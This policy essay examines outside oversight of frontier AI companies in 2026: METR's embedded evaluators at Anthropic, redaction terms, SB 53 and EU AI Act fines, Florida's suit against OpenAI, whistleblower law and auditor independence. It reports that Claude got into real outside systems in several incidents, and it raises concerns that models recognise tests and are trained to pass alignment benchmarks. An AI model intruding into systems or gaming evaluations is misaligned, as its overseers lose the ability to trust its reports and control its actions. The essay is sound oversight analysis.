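In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators on nearly the same terms as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had started. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR staff received company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over what they publish. It may still require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customers' data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction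 justified. Evaluators need more than access, and Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An outside check can uncover problems before the evaluator has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nobody seems to have hidden the fourth case, but a company that has to hand over its records must first find them, and it would rather discover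 an embarrassing one before the evaluator does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's second risk report, from August 2026, was 186 pages long. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further doubts, including that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

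Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They read the internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public one, but they had no other access and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

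A risk that is low because models are not yet capable enough may soon rise, since Anthropic is working to make them more capable. The three reviewers' agreement is also limited evidence that the risk is low, because they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher one. In an invented example, a reviewer would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 70% confident beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 79% confident after the reviewer calls it low.

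Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. That counts in its favour, because a company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to use that right. However, when a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it lets through.

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before, in a May review of an earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR then reviewed a revised version of the report and expected Anthropic to change the public version to match.

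By November METR had much deeper access and could compare Anthropic's public account of its research with its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version of the August report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But the wording was still selective truth of the kind Lyon and Maxwell modelled, and only somebody with the private figures could have caught it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*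 (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public has to take much of METR's November work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible concern in a race, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Anthropic's redaction rights for this assessment covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three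 weeks earlier. METR and Anthropic may have agreed on the terms before that announcement.

Companies can redact less than this. In February and March, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

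Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, roughly 880 for each METR evaluator. METR's later criticisms suggest that it is more independent than Gyges feared. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because no law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

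### Fines for breaking a published framework

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the latest index as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. California's SB 53 is a partial replacement because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

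The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first prominent allegation under the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan also quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who rejected OpenAI's defence that its framework was ambiguous. Calvin thought the company should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action had become public by early December. Outsiders cannot tell whether the state cleared OpenAI, is still investigating or never looked into the complaint.

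California's fine would be a weak deterrent even if it were certain to be imposed. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week. If a safeguard cost it 1% of one week's revenue, skipping the safeguard would save $13 million. With a 20% chance of detection, honesty would save the company money only if it expected to lose more than $65 million when caught. The fine for a single violation would account for $1 million of that, and the rest would have to come from damage to the company's reputation.

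The EU's AI Act allows a much larger penalty. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the company in the example even if regulators caught only one offender in a hundred.

### When a safety claim deceives consumers

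American states can also use their consumer-protection laws. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in what the state called the first such lawsuit led by a state (Fortune, 2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. According to PPC Land, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with what the state says happened to users.

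Florida still has to prove this. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". But if the case proceeds, the state can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. A lawsuit can therefore make pretence more likely to be exposed, as well as more expensive.

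Florida's law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including one where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 users, the total could reach $100 million. Naming Altman personally also matters, because an executive may care more about his own liability than about a fine that shareholders pay.

Consumer law works best for claims that affect what people buy or how they use it, such as whether a chatbot is suitable for children. Few subscribers choose a chatbot because its developer tests for biological weapons risks, so a court might decide that a false claim about those tests was not material. Broad statements of good intentions are hard to challenge, as in securities cases, because courts may treat them as puffery.

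### Protection for people who report

Evidence that a company has broken its safety framework will usually come from someone who works there. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

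The law does not protect staff who take the same evidence to a journalist or a safety group, so it would not have helped the three safety researchers who left OpenAI in October, if they did what the company reportedly alleged. It also does not cover people like Jacob Coxon, who built models rather than managing their risks. However, an older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government.

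A good whistleblowing policy may not protect anyone if the company punishes critics in other ways. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable in quality, but its reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

SB 53 also pays informants nothing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied large American frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where informants could collect a share of the money the government recovered, and 14% in industries where they could not. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards matter. A similar reward would do little under SB 53 because the fines are so small. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is $300,000, so an employee with $3 million in unvested shares would still lose heavily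 by speaking out.

### How companies can adapt to being checked

Once a promise becomes enforceable, a company has a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's charge that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, one with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable concern, since a company that could be sued over every detail of an experimental policy might stop experimenting. But the arrangement leaves the more demanding document largely outside the law. SB 53 still prohibits Anthropic from lying about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the lie concerns, but the company could openly abandon a voluntary safeguard without violating that prohibition.

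Scorecards tempt companies that want only a better grade to start with the easiest improvements. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would require real sacrifices, such as restoring a pledge to pause, but other items, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, mostly require a document. The grading panel's discretion limits how much a company can gain this way, as it did for Meta, but it also makes the grades harder for anyone else to reproduce.

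Even tests of the model itself can mislead. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without improving their behaviour in general. Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false.

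Auditors may become lenient if the companies they inspect can replace them. No study has measured this among frontier AI developers, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured it among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

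Duflo and her co-authors then moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed.

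METR's work at Anthropic shares one feature with the new system, because Anthropic does not pay METR. But Anthropic chose METR, and nobody routinely repeats METR's work. The auditors that companies hire under the Accord will have none of the Gujarat safeguards unless the companies add them. Governments could collect a fee from every developer, assign auditors from a common pool and have their own testers repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the audits. The pool would be small at first, because few people outside the companies can do the work. Rechecking would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a probe in the same chimney. A second team could repeat a search of transcripts or an attempt to defeat a filter, but it could not recheck in the same way a judgement that a future model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

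In Gujarat, the regulator could also impose serious penalties when an honest audit exposed a polluter. It could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it reserved such measures mostly for extreme polluters. The dirtiest plants reduced their emissions most. In California, an honest audit that found an AI developer had ignored its own framework could currently expose the developer to a fine of $1 million per violation.
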